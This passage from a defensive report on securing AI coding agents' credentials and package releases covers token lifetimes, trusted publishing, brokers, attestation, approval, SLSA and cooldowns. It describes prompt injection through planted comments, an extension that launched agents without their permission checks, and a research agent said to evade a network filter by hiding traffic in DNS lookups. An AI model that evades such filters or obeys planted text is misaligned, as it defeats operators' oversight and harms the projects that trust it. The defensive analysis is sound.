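Much of the change remains optional. Developers of new apps can switch it off, which GitHub allows for login software that can't yet renew tokens. Older apps keep issuing long-lived tokens until their developers opt in. Tokens issued before they opt in, including any that were stolen, keep working until somebody revokes them.

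The refresh token expires after six months without use, but each renewal produces a new one, so a thief who keeps renewing can keep access indefinitely. Renewal normally also requires the app's secret, but GitHub waives that requirement for tokens issued through the "device flow", a sign-in method suited to command-line programs. If an operator copies both tokens from such a program onto an agent's server, an attacker who reads them there can keep renewing access without the app's secret.

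Each refresh token works only once, which could help an operator notice a theft. If the thief renews first, the operator's next renewal fails. But an operator who mistakes this for a glitch might sign in again. That wouldn't necessarily remove the thief, because GitHub allows up to ten tokens for the same user, app and permissions.

Eight hours is also plenty for a prepared attacker. The one who stole asyncapi-bot's token had published malicious packages in less than two.

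### Trusted publishing as an exchange of messages

A project can avoid storing a registry token at all. Trusted publishing uses OpenID Connect (OIDC), a standard that lets one service vouch to another for who or what is making a request. PyPI's *Internals and Technical Details* explains the exchange, which works like this for a project on GitHub:

1. A maintainer tells PyPI which pipeline to trust, for example the workflow release.yml in the repository example/parser. PyPI looks up the permanent ID number of the repository's owner and stores it.
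2. When a release starts, the job asks GitHub for an identity token. This is a short statement with GitHub's signature that names the repository, its owner's ID and the workflow.
3. The job sends the identity token to PyPI.
4. PyPI checks the signature and compares the statement with the pipelines that projects have registered.
5. If it finds a match, PyPI returns an upload token that lasts 15 minutes and covers every project that trusts this pipeline.
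6. The job uploads the package with that token.

npm uses a similar exchange. In both cases the registry learns only that an approved pipeline is asking. It doesn't learn who wrote the code or why the job is running. If an attacker gets code into the right job, GitHub's statement about that job is still true, and the registry has no reason to refuse. PyPI's *Security model and considerations* therefore advises maintainers to "treat your Trusted Publishers as if they are API tokens".

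This happened to TanStack, a group of widely used JavaScript libraries, on 11 May 2026. NIST's *CVE-2026-45321 Detail* (2026) records 84 malicious versions of 42 packages, published within about six minutes through the project's legitimate trusted-publishing arrangement. The attacker had not changed the publishing workflow.

According to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026), the attacker had opened a harmless-looking pull request the day before. It triggered an unsafe pull_request_target workflow, which let the attacker plant files in the build pipeline's shared cache. When maintainers later merged unrelated changes, the release job loaded those files. The malware ran during the tests, took the identity token from the job's memory and published directly, without stealing an npm token. Outside researchers noticed within about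 20 minutes, and TanStack acknowledged that detection could have taken far longer if the malware had not broken some tests.

PyPI recommends a separate publishing job that only fetches the finished files and uploads them. This would have kept the identity token out of reach of the malware in TanStack's test job. But malware that runs during the build can alter the files, and the publishing job would then upload the altered files with a valid credential.

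The owner's ID number matters when a company closes. If the company deletes its GitHub account and a stranger registers the old name, the stranger's repository can look identical, but PyPI refuses the upload because the ID is different. For GitLab, PyPI compares only names. The ID check also doesn't stop someone who buys the original GitHub account, because the ID stays with the account.

Former staff can leave access behind too. PyPI attaches a trusted pipeline to the project rather than to the person who registered the pipeline, so removing that person from the project leaves the pipeline in place.

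Many projects have yet to adopt trusted publishing. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) found that 40% of sampled PyPI packages had at least one release with a named trusted publisher, and 13% of sampled crates.io packages had a trusted-publishing record. The samples contain only packages that release fairly often, so the shares among all packages may well be lower.

### Keeping secrets out of the agent's reach

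The agent still needs keys for GitHub and for its model. If these keys are in its environment or files, malware in any package it installs can read them, as happened to LiteLLM's users in March. An operator can instead put the keys in a broker, a separate program that the agent's requests must pass through. The agent sends a request without the key, and the broker checks the destination, adds the key and forwards the request.

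In *CapSeal*, Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026) describe the aim as giving the agent a narrow ability to act instead of a secret it can both use and reveal. *Caging the Agents* (2026) applies this idea to agents at a healthcare company. Each agent has a companion program that holds its credentials, so an attacker who takes over the agent can reach the companion program but not the credentials.

Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, tested a broker that their own company sells, and all 16 of their checks passed. Code in the agent's sandbox made an authenticated request to GitHub. The researchers then searched 20 environment variables, 12 common file locations and the replies of three services that echo whatever they receive, and did not find the credential.

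That test was small and run by an interested party, but the researchers openly acknowledge the broker's limits. On their own 25-point scale, it cut the risk from credentials left in the agent's environment from 20 to 4. The risk from an over-privileged connection fell only from 20 to 15. These scores are expert judgments, but the difference makes sense, because when a broker adds a powerful token to the agent's request, the agent can still use that token's permissions.

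Restricting a secret to one destination doesn't solve this either. *Aegis OS* (2026) gives the example of a GitHub token that a broker will send only to GitHub. The token stays hidden, but an agent under an attacker's influence could still use it to leak private code in a public gist, GitHub's format for sharing snippets.

### Tokens and keys tied to one machine

A thief can use a stolen bearer token from any machine, but a key-bound token works only with the matching private key. Under DPoP, one standard for key-bound tokens, the agent's software creates a public and a private key, and the service issues a token tied to the public key. With every request, the software must then send a fresh proof signed with the private key, and the service rejects any request without one.

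This would make a token found in a log file useless by itself. But an operator can't add the protection alone, because the service has to support it, and GitHub still instructs OAuth apps to send a plain bearer token.

The private key also needs protection, or a thief will copy both. Many computers contain a security chip, such as a Trusted Platform Module (TPM) or Apple's Secure Enclave, that can create a key and sign with it without ever releasing it. As the CodeRabbit case suggested, this stops malware from copying the key but not from requesting signatures while it runs on the same machine.

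### Remote attestation

A valid signature shows that the right key was used, but the machine that holds the key may have changed. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) points out that an agent can present correct credentials while running an altered model on tampered infrastructure.

Remote attestation uses evidence from the hardware to check which software a machine has loaded. When the machine starts, the hardware calculates a fingerprint of the software it loads. A verifier sends a random number, and the hardware signs the number and the fingerprint and returns them. The random number prevents an attacker from reusing an old answer. If the fingerprint matches an approved version, the verifier can release the agent's keys to that machine.

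The strongest protection uses a trusted execution environment, a protected area that keeps its contents secret from the rest of the computer. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) notes that cloud companies sell this as "confidential computing". If an operator rents its servers, this could stop the hosting company from reading the agent's tokens out of memory.

Attestation shows which program is running, but not whether it is safe. CodeRabbit's server could have passed attestation while running the researchers' code, because the approved software loaded that code. Planted text doesn't change the program's fingerprint, and an altered reply from a model gateway wouldn't either if the gateway runs elsewhere.

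### Human approval of releases

None of these measures can tell whether the operator wants a particular action. For high-risk actions, a service can require a person to confirm.

npm's staged publishing does this for releases. According to InfoQ (2026), a pipeline can place a version in the queue without a second factor and with any type of token, so only the approval interrupts the automation. A maintainer can also make a trusted pipeline stage-only, in which case npm rejects its attempts to publish directly. GitHub made staging generally available on 22 May 2026, eleven days after the TanStack attack. With stage-only pipelines, the TanStack malware could have filled the queue with 84 versions, but nobody could have installed them without a maintainer's approval.

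The protection depends on closing other ways to publish. GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026) explains that a package can now trust several pipelines and that a request needs to match only one of them, so restrictions on one don't apply to the others. If a project makes its main pipeline stage-only but forgets an old one that can publish directly, an attacker can use the old one. However, a thief with a stolen npm token can no longer add such a pipeline, because GitHub now requires an interactive second factor for changes to trusted publishing.

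Approval also works only if the approver would notice something wrong. Two versions of each of 42 packages published within minutes would look strange to anyone, but a release that the maintainer was expecting would not look strange if one file had been altered. Some projects require a second approver, who might miss the change too.

### The Agent Authenticator design

Ganesan (2026), in *Agent Authenticator*, combines most of these defences in one design, published in November. It starts from five incidents, including the "s1ngularity" attack on the development tool Nx, in which malicious packages took 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines. Ganesan finds four classes of failure, and the incidents already described here include examples of each:

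- **Secrets within reach.** Any program on the machine can read the credential, and a thief can use it anywhere. LiteLLM's PyPI token was one.
- **Controls inside the agent.** An attacker who controls the agent can switch off its safeguards, as the tampered Trivy extension did when it started coding agents without their permission checks.
- **Excessive scope.** The credential permits more than the task needs, or lasts longer. LiteLLM's agents had the organisation owner's token for opening pull requests.
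- **Missing attribution.** The service can't tell the agent from its user, and nothing links an action to a person who approved it. This made the Fedora case hard to resolve.

Passkeys are the model for protecting an agent's keys. They let people log in with a key stored on their phone or computer. Each key works for only one website, and the browser checks which site is requesting the login, so a fake site can't trick the user into logging in. But a person has to approve each login, so an unattended agent can't use passkeys this way.

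In Ganesan's design, a separate program called the authenticator holds the agent's keys, one for each service. The agent requests signatures from it but never receives a key. The runtime, the software that starts the agent and manages its connections, gives the authenticator the address of the server the agent is connecting to. If planted text sends the agent to an attacker's server, the runtime reports that server's real address, and the authenticator has no key for it.

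A person sets the agent's limits in a mandate, a signed statement of which services and resources the agent may use, which actions it may take, and when that permission ends. The mandate also lists the actions that need fresh approval. If the mandate allows it, the agent can pass part of its authority to another agent, but it can't grant authority it doesn't have.

Service operators also need to know how well the keys are protected. The design sorts the many kinds of hardware evidence into four assurance levels, so a registry could, for example, require level 2 for publishing.

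| Level | How the agent's keys are protected |
|---|---|
| 3 | In a trusted execution environment that also isolates the agent's code and measures the runtime |
| 2 | In a security chip, with the computer's other software not isolated |
| 1 | In the operating system's key store, or by a cloud identity alone |
| 0 | In ordinary software |

### One pull request and one release

Suppose a maintainer named Dana lets an agent work on a small npm package called parser. Her laptop has a security chip, so it reaches level 2. She signs a mandate that lets the agent open pull requests on parser's repository for 30 days and requires her approval for every release. This example assumes that GitHub and npm accept the design's signatures, but neither is known to do so.

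The agent fixes a bug and asks to open a pull request. The runtime reports that the connection goes to GitHub, and GitHub sends a random challenge. The authenticator confirms that the action is in the mandate and signs a statement containing the challenge, the destination, the action, the assurance level and a counter that rises each time. GitHub checks each of these and issues a short-lived, key-bound token, all without any action from Dana.

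After Dana merges the change, the agent asks to publish version 2.4.1. The authenticator uses a different key for npm. It checks the mandate, which requires approval, and sends a summary to her phone. She confirms with her own passkey. Her signature covers that one action, so the agent can't use it again for version 2.4.2. If she declines, npm never receives a valid request.

The summary would need to include a digest of the package file. If Dana approved only the name and version, malware on the laptop could swap the file before the upload.

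The authenticator writes a signed record of both requests, and would also record a refusal. Each record contains a fingerprint of the previous one, so changing an old record breaks the chain. The authenticator also includes the latest fingerprint in the statements it sends to GitHub and npm, and regularly files it with an outside log. An administrator could still stop the authenticator, but that would leave a visible gap in the records.

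In the Fedora case, such records could have shown whether the contributor's own agent had requested the changes and under whose mandate. They would not show the reason for the request, so investigators would still need the session logs.

### What the design leaves out

Nobody has built a full Agent Authenticator. Ganesan reports no measurements of speed or usability, and the security analysis is informal. In Ganesan's own judgment, the design would block three of the paper's five incidents and contain the other two.

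The design does not try to protect against attackers who have administrator or kernel privileges on a developer's machine (the kernel is the core of the operating system and controls the rest of it). It also does not cover a compromised identity provider (the service that manages a company's logins), physical attacks on the secure hardware, or approvers who knowingly allow harm.

The kernel exclusion is significant. On a laptop, the authenticator signs only for programs it launched, but most desktop systems can't prove to it which program is making a request. An attacker with full control of the machine could therefore pose as the agent. The attacker couldn't copy the key off the chip, and Dana's phone would still prompt for releases, but the attacker could do everything else the mandate allows.

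For services that don't accept its signatures, the authenticator can obtain ordinary tokens through a broker, and it records those actions at level 1 at most. Until GitHub and npm accept the signatures, an operator would get something closer to a good broker than to the full design.

### Sandboxes that exist now

A sandbox limits what the agent can access, regardless of what it can sign. *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment* (Vyskočil, Pöschel and Knüpfer, 2026) presents Terok, an open-source system that operators can already install. Terok runs each task in its own container, an isolated environment on the host computer. A firewall blocks connections the user has not allowed, and a vault outside the container adds the real keys to requests.

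Terok's fourth safeguard, which the Agent Authenticator lacks, is that the agent works on a private copy of the repository, and its commits stay there until a person forwards them to GitHub. The authenticator would let an agent push straight to any repository its mandate covers, even if the agent had made a bad change after reading a planted comment. With Terok, a person can see that change first, but GitHub receives no signed evidence of who or what made it.

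A second system, *Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026), offers stronger isolation and signed records. It runs each job in a small virtual machine without a network card. Everything that leaves the machine passes through a few controlled channels, where a signer that the agent can't reach decides whether to allow each request and records it. The machine can't look up internet addresses by itself, which blocks a method that OpenAI reported in September 2026, in which a research agent got past a network filter by hiding its traffic in such lookups.

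The project passed all 13 of its end-to-end checks, and automated tests with malformed input found nine faults, which Ghosh says are fixed. But Tracekit Box doesn't assess the content an agent sends to a permitted service, so the leak through a public gist would remain possible. Tracekit Box and Terok also depend on the host computer being secure, because someone who controls it can reach the real keys. The Agent Authenticator's highest level, by contrast, is designed to withstand an altered cloud image.

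The two approaches would work well together, and Ganesan suggests studying virtual machines as a fix for the weak check on laptops. For now, a sandbox with a broker is the practical option for operators. Version 12 of npm's command-line tool, released in July 2026, adds some protection. GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) reports that the tool no longer runs packages' install scripts unless the user allows them. The TanStack malware started through an install script. However, a malicious package can still act when a program loads it.

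### Four tests

The table shows how the defences apply in four cases, assuming each defence works as designed: a buyer acquires a closed operator's business, a thief copies a token, somebody seizes a running server, and a stranger plants text.

| Defence | Closed company | Stolen token | Seized server | Planted text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | Limit the buyer | Limit the thief | Limit the holder | Limit the agent |
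| Short-lived tokens | Buyer can renew them | Stop late use | Holder can renew them | No effect |
| Trusted publishing | Stops a reused GitHub name on PyPI, not a bought account | Leaves no registry token to steal | Leaves no registry token on the server | No effect if the change reaches a release |
| Secrets in a broker | No effect | Stops theft by the agent's tools | Little, if the broker is there too | Stops leaks of keys, not misuse |
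| Key-bound tokens, keys in hardware | No effect if the buyer gets the hardware | Make the copy useless | Holder may still request signatures | No effect |
| Remote attestation | Unchanged software passes | Little by itself | Can reveal altered software | No effect |
| Human approval of releases | Works if the approver is outside the company | Blocks the release | Blocks the release if the approver's device is elsewhere | Works if the approver notices |

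A stolen token is the easiest threat to stop, since any one of several defences can block it. The technical measures are least effective when a company is sold, because the buyer has the right machine, the right keys and the approved software, so every check passes as designed. A mandate would eventually expire, but a buyer who also controls the company's logins might be able to issue another.

In this case, an approver who doesn't work for the operator protects the project. If the project's own maintainers approve releases on npm, a new owner can't publish without them. If the operator supplies both the agent and the approver, the project has little protection beyond narrow permissions and prompt revocation.

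Planted text is hard to defend against for a similar reason. The agent uses its own credentials on its own machine, which is what most of these defences check for. Only narrow permissions, limits on where data can go and human review help much.

### Delay, money and lock-in

The main drawback of approval is the time it takes. Suppose an operator's agents open 200 pull requests and prepare five releases a week, and each takes five minutes to check. Approving only the releases would take 25 minutes, while approving everything would take about 17 hours. People asked to approve everything will probably stop reading, and Vyskočil and colleagues expect most developers to choose "allow all" sooner or later. Terok users don't have to approve every command, but they still have to review the finished work, which the researchers admit is hard if an agent is hiding something.

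Waiting for approval can also delay an urgent security fix if the only maintainer is asleep. On npm, GitHub disables the approval button until a malware scan finishes. Tracekit Box holds a connection to an unlisted address for up to two minutes so a person can approve it, which means an agent working overnight may get stuck. LiteLLM relaxed its approval rule to release more often, and other companies will be tempted to do the same if their controls are slow.

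Terok and Tracekit Box are open source, and Tracekit Box's full test, including downloading and starting a virtual machine, takes 28.5 seconds. But confidential computing normally costs more than an ordinary server, and somebody has to update the approved fingerprints after every software change. A volunteer project may not have the money or time to set all this up.

Trusted publishing limits a project to the pipelines its registry supports. PyPI accepts GitHub, GitLab, Google Cloud and ActiveState, while CircleCI's *Publish to PyPI using OIDC trusted publishing* still labels the company's version a preview. A project on an unsupported service must keep a stored token, which on npm must be replaced at least every 90 days. Attestation similarly makes a project depend on the chip makers and cloud companies that sign the evidence.

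The OpenJS Foundation, which supports many JavaScript projects, marked trusted publishing "Not Yet Recommended" in guidance that seems to date from around November 2025. npm has since added staging, which removes the most serious objection, that a compromised pipeline can publish by itself. A project that adopts trusted publishing on npm should also turn on the stage-only setting.

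## What receiving projects can check before code is released

The operator's defences do little to protect a project if the operator has sold the business or never set those defences up. The project usually can't find out which has happened, but it can assume that the account is already hostile and work out how much harm the account could still do. Before a malicious change reaches users, somebody has to merge, build, publish and install it, and a check is possible at each step.

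### Limits on what the account can change

An AI agent's account needs special limits if it has the write role, but not if it only proposes changes from a fork, because then it can't merge anything. A bug fix rarely requires changes to the workflow files, the release settings, the list of dependencies or the instruction files that other agents read. GitHub lets a project name "code owners" for chosen files and require their approval for any change to them. If people own those files, the agent can go on fixing bugs but can't redirect a release by itself. It could still put something harmful in an ordinary source file, so the rest of the code needs review too.

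The most detailed public standard for such rules is SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts). Version 1.2, released in November 2025, added a "source track" on how projects write, review and manage code (SLSA, 2025). SLSA's *Source* describes four levels, each including the ones before it.

| Level | What the project does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Keeps its code in a version control system such as Git |
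| 2 | Preserves each branch's history and records who changed it and when |
| 3 | Enforces its own rules on chosen branches and tags |
| 4 | Has two trusted people agree to every change on a protected branch |

Some of the detailed requirements would have helped in the 2026 attacks. One prohibits anyone from deleting a release tag or moving it, as the Trivy attacker did. At level 4, approval applies to the final version of a change, so an account can't get a harmless patch approved and then add another commit before the merge.

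Under SLSA, a project must also follow its rules continuously. If it switches a rule off, even briefly, its record of following that rule must restart from a later commit. An attacker with an administrator's token can still disable branch protection, as the LiteLLM attacker did, but anyone who checked such a record could see the gap. An AI-operated account should never have the admin role, because it could then remove every other limit in this section.

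### The arithmetic of two approvals

Requiring two approvals seems to make an attack much harder. Suppose a thief has a 5% chance of stealing each approver's credential in a given year. If the two thefts are independent, the thief has a 0.25% chance (0.05 × 0.05) of stealing both.

Now suppose the approvers also share a system that exposes both credentials, such as a build pipeline that stores their tokens, and an attacker has a 2% chance of breaching it. In the other 98% of cases, the attacker can still try to steal the two credentials separately:

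0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0025 = 0.02245, or about 2.2%

This is nine times the figure for independent approvers, and nearly all of the risk comes from the shared system. Adding a third approver who depends on the same system would lower the total only to about 2.0%, while halving the chance that the system is breached would lower it to about 1.2%. In the LiteLLM attack, a two-person release rule had been temporarily relaxed, and the attacker satisfied it with two tokens stolen from the same pipeline.

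If a project assumes the first account is compromised, the chance that the second is compromised too is still 5% with independent approvers. With the shared system, the first account's total risk is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05, or 6.9%, and the chance that both are compromised is 0.02245. The chance that the second is compromised, given that the first is, is therefore 0.02245 ÷ 0.069, or about 33%. A project that learns of one theft has good reason to distrust every account that used the same system.

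SLSA's two-person review rule counts the author of a change as one of the two people if someone else reviews it. This is reasonable between two maintainers who know each other. For an agent's pull request, it would be safer to require two reviewers besides the author, because the author's own approval is no safeguard if the author is hostile. A small project may not have two other people to review the change.

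The calculation covers only stolen credentials. A reviewer whose account is secure can still approve a bad patch, as Anaconda's developers did after nathan95 politely answered their questions.

### Can two agents approve each other's work?

SLSA defines a "trusted person" as a human, so an AI-operated account can't be one. It defines a "trusted robot" as automation that the project has authorised for defined tasks and whose identity and code no single person can influence. A project can exempt a trusted robot from the two-person rule, and SLSA gives Dependabot as an example.

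A general coding agent fits this definition badly, because its operator can often change its instructions without anyone else's involvement and a stranger's comment may influence what it does. A project could still exempt the agent, but that would remove the check on the account the project was worried about.

Whether two agents are independent depends on the attack. If they run on the same host, an intruder who can read its memory gets both tokens. If they send their requests through the same model gateway, anyone who controls the gateway can alter both reviews. Separate hosts and gateways would remove those shared weaknesses but wouldn't help much against planted text if both agents use the same model.

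Suppose a forged comment fools that model 40% of the time, within the range Choi and colleagues measured for one common data format. If the two agents' mistakes were independent, the comment would fool both 16% of the time. If the second agent always failed when the first did, the figure would be 40%, and the second review would add nothing. The real figure is probably in between, but an attacker can rent the same model and test different comments on it first, which should push the figure towards 40%.

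A second agent would be more useful if it ran a different model on another company's servers and saw only the code change, not the discussion around it. It might catch ordinary bugs as well as malicious code. But it should be an extra check before a person decides whether to release the code, since the attacker may be able to rent that model too.

### Keeping merging apart from publishing

A project can ensure that no single account can both merge a change and publish it. Jia Tan needed both permissions for the xz-utils backdoor, and the thief who stole asyncapi-bot's token got both from that one token.

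If a different person has to approve each release, a hostile account with merge rights can get its code only as far as the main branch. npm's staged publishing can provide this separation, while trusted publishing alone can't.

The approver also needs something to check, at minimum a list of the changes since the last release and a comparison of the package with the tagged code. Waiting a day or two between the last merge and the release would give other maintainers time to notice a change that one tired reviewer let through.

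### What a signature proves

To sign a package, the publisher's software calculates a digest of the file and signs the digest with a private key. A user with the matching public key can then check that the file hasn't changed since the signing and that somebody with the private key signed it. A plain checksum, which is just a published digest, can help a user check that the file hasn't changed, but it doesn't identify who made the file.

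Kalu and Davis (2025), in *Why Software Signing (Still) Matters*, consider whether signatures are still worth using now that registries check who uploads each package. They count the parties a user has to trust. A direct transfer from producer to user involves two parties, a registry adds a third, and a mirror or company cache adds a fourth. A signature may be redundant for somebody who downloads straight from a well-secured registry, but a user who gets the file from a mirror can't rely on the registry's checks and needs another way to tell that nobody has altered it.

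Registries can fail as well. Attackers broke into RubyGems.org, the Ruby language's package registry, in 2013. A bug found there in 2016 could have let someone replace certain uploaded packages. Kalu and Davis make a good case that signatures would help in such cases.

A signature can't show that the person who used the key was its rightful owner or meant well. Checking LiteLLM's genuine signatures in October, for example, would have revealed tampering by a mirror but not the malicious code already in the Docker images.

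### What a provenance record proves

A build provenance record is a signed statement of which build service produced a package, from which repository and with which workflow. If a project normally publishes these records, a missing or mismatched record can expose a package that a thief built elsewhere and uploaded straight to the registry with a stolen token.

The TanStack attack in May got around this because the malicious code ran inside the real pipeline. According to SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026), the 84 malicious packages had valid records naming the correct builder, repository and workflow. A user who required the expected builder would still have accepted them. The records were accurate about where the packages came from, but they did not show whether TanStack's maintainers wanted that code in them.

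Several reports said the packages met SLSA's Build Level 3. SLSA disputes this and puts npm's built-in provenance at Level 2, which requires a hosted build service and an authenticated record. Level 3 also requires isolation between builds, so that one build cannot plant files in a cache that another uses, reach the key that signs the records, or alter the environment of a later build. The TanStack attacker planted files in a shared cache, altered the environment of a later build, and took the identity token that let them obtain a valid signature.

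A Level 3 platform would therefore probably have stopped this attack. The SLSA project has an interest in defending its standard, but it acknowledges that even Level 3 doesn't cover whether the source code is good or whether a workflow starts under safe conditions. If an account's operator persuaded a reviewer to merge malicious code, the resulting build would still get a valid Level 3 record.

| Check | What a valid result shows | How malicious code can still pass |
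|---|---|---|
| Checksum | The file matches a published digest | The attacker published both |
| Signature | A holder of the key signed this exact file | A thief has the key, or the pipeline signs the attacker's code |
| Build provenance | The named pipeline produced the package | The attacker's code ran in the pipeline or was already in the source |
| Source record | The change followed the project's review rules | The reviewers missed the problem |
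| Independent rebuild | The same source produces the same file elsewhere | The malicious code is in the source |

An independent rebuild would have been a strong check in the TanStack case, because another organisation's machine would not have had the poisoned cache. Rebuilding works best where builds are reproducible, meaning the same source always produces an identical file. The source record is more useful against a hostile account with merge rights, because it can show who approved the change.

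Another, much simpler sign of the TanStack attack was that both workflow runs that published malicious packages to npm ended in failure. According to SLSA, the maintainers could have found out within minutes from an alert for packages published during failed runs.

None of these records protects users when the whole project gets a new owner. A working draft of the SLSA standard says the standard can't directly stop a producer who deliberately publishes malicious code. An older draft gives the example of a browser extension whose author sells it to someone who adds hidden cryptocurrency mining. The new owner can sign every release and follow every rule, much as Polyfill's buyer could.

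### Waiting before installing a new version

Users can avoid many malicious releases by waiting before they install new versions. During this waiting period, often called a cooldown, an update tool or package manager ignores any version younger than a set age. If somebody discovers the malware and the registry removes it during that time, the user never receives it.

The case for waiting depends on how quickly people find malicious packages. Some of the detection times below come from GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* and Datadog Security Labs' *The case for dependency cooldowns in a post-axios world* (2026), and the others come from incidents already described.

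| Attack | Time after release |
|---|---|
| chalk, debug and other npm packages, September 2025 | Live for about 2 hours |
| Nx ("s1ngularity"), 2025 | Live for about 4 hours |
| Axios, March 2026 | Discovered after about 3 hours |
| TanStack, May 2026 | Outside researchers noticed within about 20 minutes |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | PyPI quarantined it after 104 minutes |
| xz-utils, 2024 | Discovered after about a month |

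A one-day wait would have avoided all of these attacks except xz-utils. Longer waits would avoid somewhat more. *Package managers need to cool down* (Nesbitt, 2026) cites William Woodruff's review of ten supply-chain attacks, eight of which had a window of opportunity shorter than a week. These samples probably make waiting look more effective than it is, because they include only attacks that have been discovered.

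Datadog Security Labs expects some patient attackers to delay their malware until the usual waiting period has passed. The operator of a hostile account that has spent months earning trust could presumably wait another week. Code that does nothing at installation also takes longer to find.

The main drawback of cooldowns is that they delay good updates too. In *On dependency cooldowns*, insanitybit (2025) objects that users will wait longer for bug fixes and security patches, and doubts that cooldowns are effective. Since July 2026, GitHub's Dependabot has waited three days by default before proposing an ordinary update, but it still proposes security updates immediately, according to GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026).

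This exemption applies only if someone has published a security advisory. If a maintainer fixes a flaw without one, the fix waits three days like any other update, and an attacker can study it in the meantime. Neither GitHub nor Datadog estimates how much harm such delays cause. Still, half of the organisations in Datadog's data had used at least one dependency within a day of its release, and few can have needed it so soon. A three-day wait with an exemption for security fixes seems a good default.

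Semgrep's *Feeling the heat from Malicious Packages?* (2026) describes a one-week wait on new package releases at a security company, where developers may exempt a package themselves if they need a new fix. This is practical, but it gives an attacker a reason to describe a malicious release as an urgent fix. That description might mislead an agent that can add its own exemptions, so a person should approve the agent's exemptions.

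Paterson argues in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* that waiting is unfair, because people who wait rely on others to install the new version first and discover the problem. If everyone waited, discovery might take longer. The LiteLLM attack in March gives this some support, because a researcher helped expose it after the malware crashed a machine. But security companies also examine new releases without using them in their own products, and they would continue to do so if every ordinary user waited, so waiting would still give some protection.

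Few projects had set a waiting period before it became the default. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,462 popular repositories that used Dependabot. By the end of April 2026, 135 of them (about 9%) had set one, most often seven days, and none of the 135 had removed it completely. Another repository had misspelled the setting, so Dependabot didn't apply the four-day wait that its file appeared to contain.

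Dependabot's default wait covers only the updates that Dependabot proposes. An agent that runs an install command gets whatever its package manager allows. By default, version 11 of pnpm, an alternative to npm's own tool, refuses package versions less than a day old. npm's tool has had a similar option since February 2026, but Robert points out that it is off by default. Python's pip has one too, and Willison notes that since April it has accepted a number of days as well as a fixed date. An operator should set the wait on the agent's own machine, in every package manager the agent can use.

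### Do coding assistants check before they install?

Signatures and provenance records help only if somebody checks them, and AI agents increasingly install the packages. Shan (2026), in *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?*, tested whether these agents check, using nine versions of each of six research-software projects. One version was unmodified, and the others added a signature, a provenance record, a list of components, a statement of the project's official channels, or some variation on these. In two versions, the wrong identity had signed the material, and in another, the project's descriptions of itself conflicted.

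Across 1,920 trials, three models then received the copies with a request to install the software. Some ran in a program that asked for approval before each command, but a script always granted it. Shan judged the results from logs of the files opened and commands run, not from the models' descriptions of what they had done.

In only nine trials (0.5%), all with Claude Sonnet 5, the assistant opened one of the trust signals before deciding whether to install. No assistant ran a command to verify one, so none could have noticed a signature from the wrong identity. The assistants opened something in 8 of 1,344 trials with valid or wrongly signed material and in 0 of 384 with unmodified copies, a difference that could easily be chance.

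Shan also ran a smaller test of three more capable models. Kimi K2.6 opened a signal in one of 72 trials, GPT-5.6 in none of 72 and Claude Fable 5 in none of 50. Fable 5 cost about a dollar per trial, ten times as much as Sonnet 5, but paying for a better model didn't lead to more checking. With only 50 trials, though, Fable 5's true rate could be as high as 7%.

The result may not carry over fully to ordinary work. The assistants were installing a copy already on the machine, without internet access, and may have had little reason to question it. Nobody told them to verify anything, and Shan used only one prompt in each program. Shan also didn't compare the assistants with human developers, who may well skip these checks just as often. The trials ran from 30 August to 3 September 2026, and newer models may behave differently.

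Even so, a project shouldn't assume that an agent will notice a bad signature. Shan concludes that the program running the assistant should check the signature before every installation, which seems right because ordinary software can do it the same way each time. The program should also refuse to install any package that fails, so that the model can't overlook a warning. The check would stop a package from the wrong source, but the TanStack packages would have passed it. A waiting period would have stopped those without requiring any judgment from the agent.

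### Ban agents, require disclosure or judge the code?

Projects disagree about whether to accept agents' contributions. In April 2024, Gentoo, a Linux distribution, banned contributions made with AI language tools. Fedora allows them but requires contributors to disclose significant AI use. Other maintainers judge the patch and don't ask how the contributor made it.

The best argument for a ban is that reviewers' time is limited. Archestra, a company with an open-source AI platform, offered $900 for a new feature and got a discussion of 253 comments, many of them from bots. Another feature request attracted 27 pull requests, most of which the contributors hadn't tried to test. Iskhakov (2026), in *Let's talk about AI slop*, reports that one team member spent half a day every week clearing up. A ban lets maintainers close such pull requests without arguing about each one.

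Archestra first tried to stop spam with two bots. One scored contributors by their merged pull requests and other signals, which helped the team tell them apart but didn't stop the spam. The other, the "AI sheriff", closed some legitimate pull requests. In April 2026 the company therefore blocked everyone who hadn't completed a registration process, which includes rules on using AI and a test meant to keep bots out. The process is a barrier to unattended accounts, but Archestra still welcomes people who use AI responsibly.

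GitHub had no simple way to admit only registered people. It could restrict comments and pull requests to previous contributors, so Archestra's system adds a small commit to the project in each registered person's name, which makes GitHub treat that person as a previous contributor. Other maintainers should be careful about relying on that status, because on this project a person can get it just by filling in a form. An attacker could register by hand and then give the login to an agent.

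If contributors disclose which changes an agent made, a project that learns the agent's operator has lost control of it can find those changes and review them first. Without disclosure, the project might have to examine every contribution from the same period. Reviewers who know an agent was involved can also keep in mind that a fluent explanation may not reflect any understanding of the code. Disclosure takes only a line in the commit message, though a dishonest contributor can leave it out.

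The strongest argument for judging only the code is that neither of the other rules works against a dishonest account. Even the best detector that Horikawa and colleagues tested raised mostly false alarms, so a project that searched for hidden agents would accuse many people unfairly. A patch is also just as dangerous or useful whether a person or an agent wrote it. But reviewing code takes time, which the projects with bans are short of, and reviewers can miss problems.

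A project that gets too many bad pull requests to handle has good reason to ban unattended agents or make contributors register. A project that accepts agents should ask for their use to be disclosed, mainly so that it can trace their work later. For security, though, it should apply the same limits on files, approvals and releases to every account, because a dangerous account may claim to belong to a person.

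## Expiry, revocation and handover of the account

A receiving project can limit what an AI-operated account may do, but the account still has to end or change hands at some point. The agent may become outdated, its operator may shut down, or a new owner may want to take over. If nobody plans for this, the account can keep its roles and keys long after everyone who understood them has left.

### Deleting the code leaves the access

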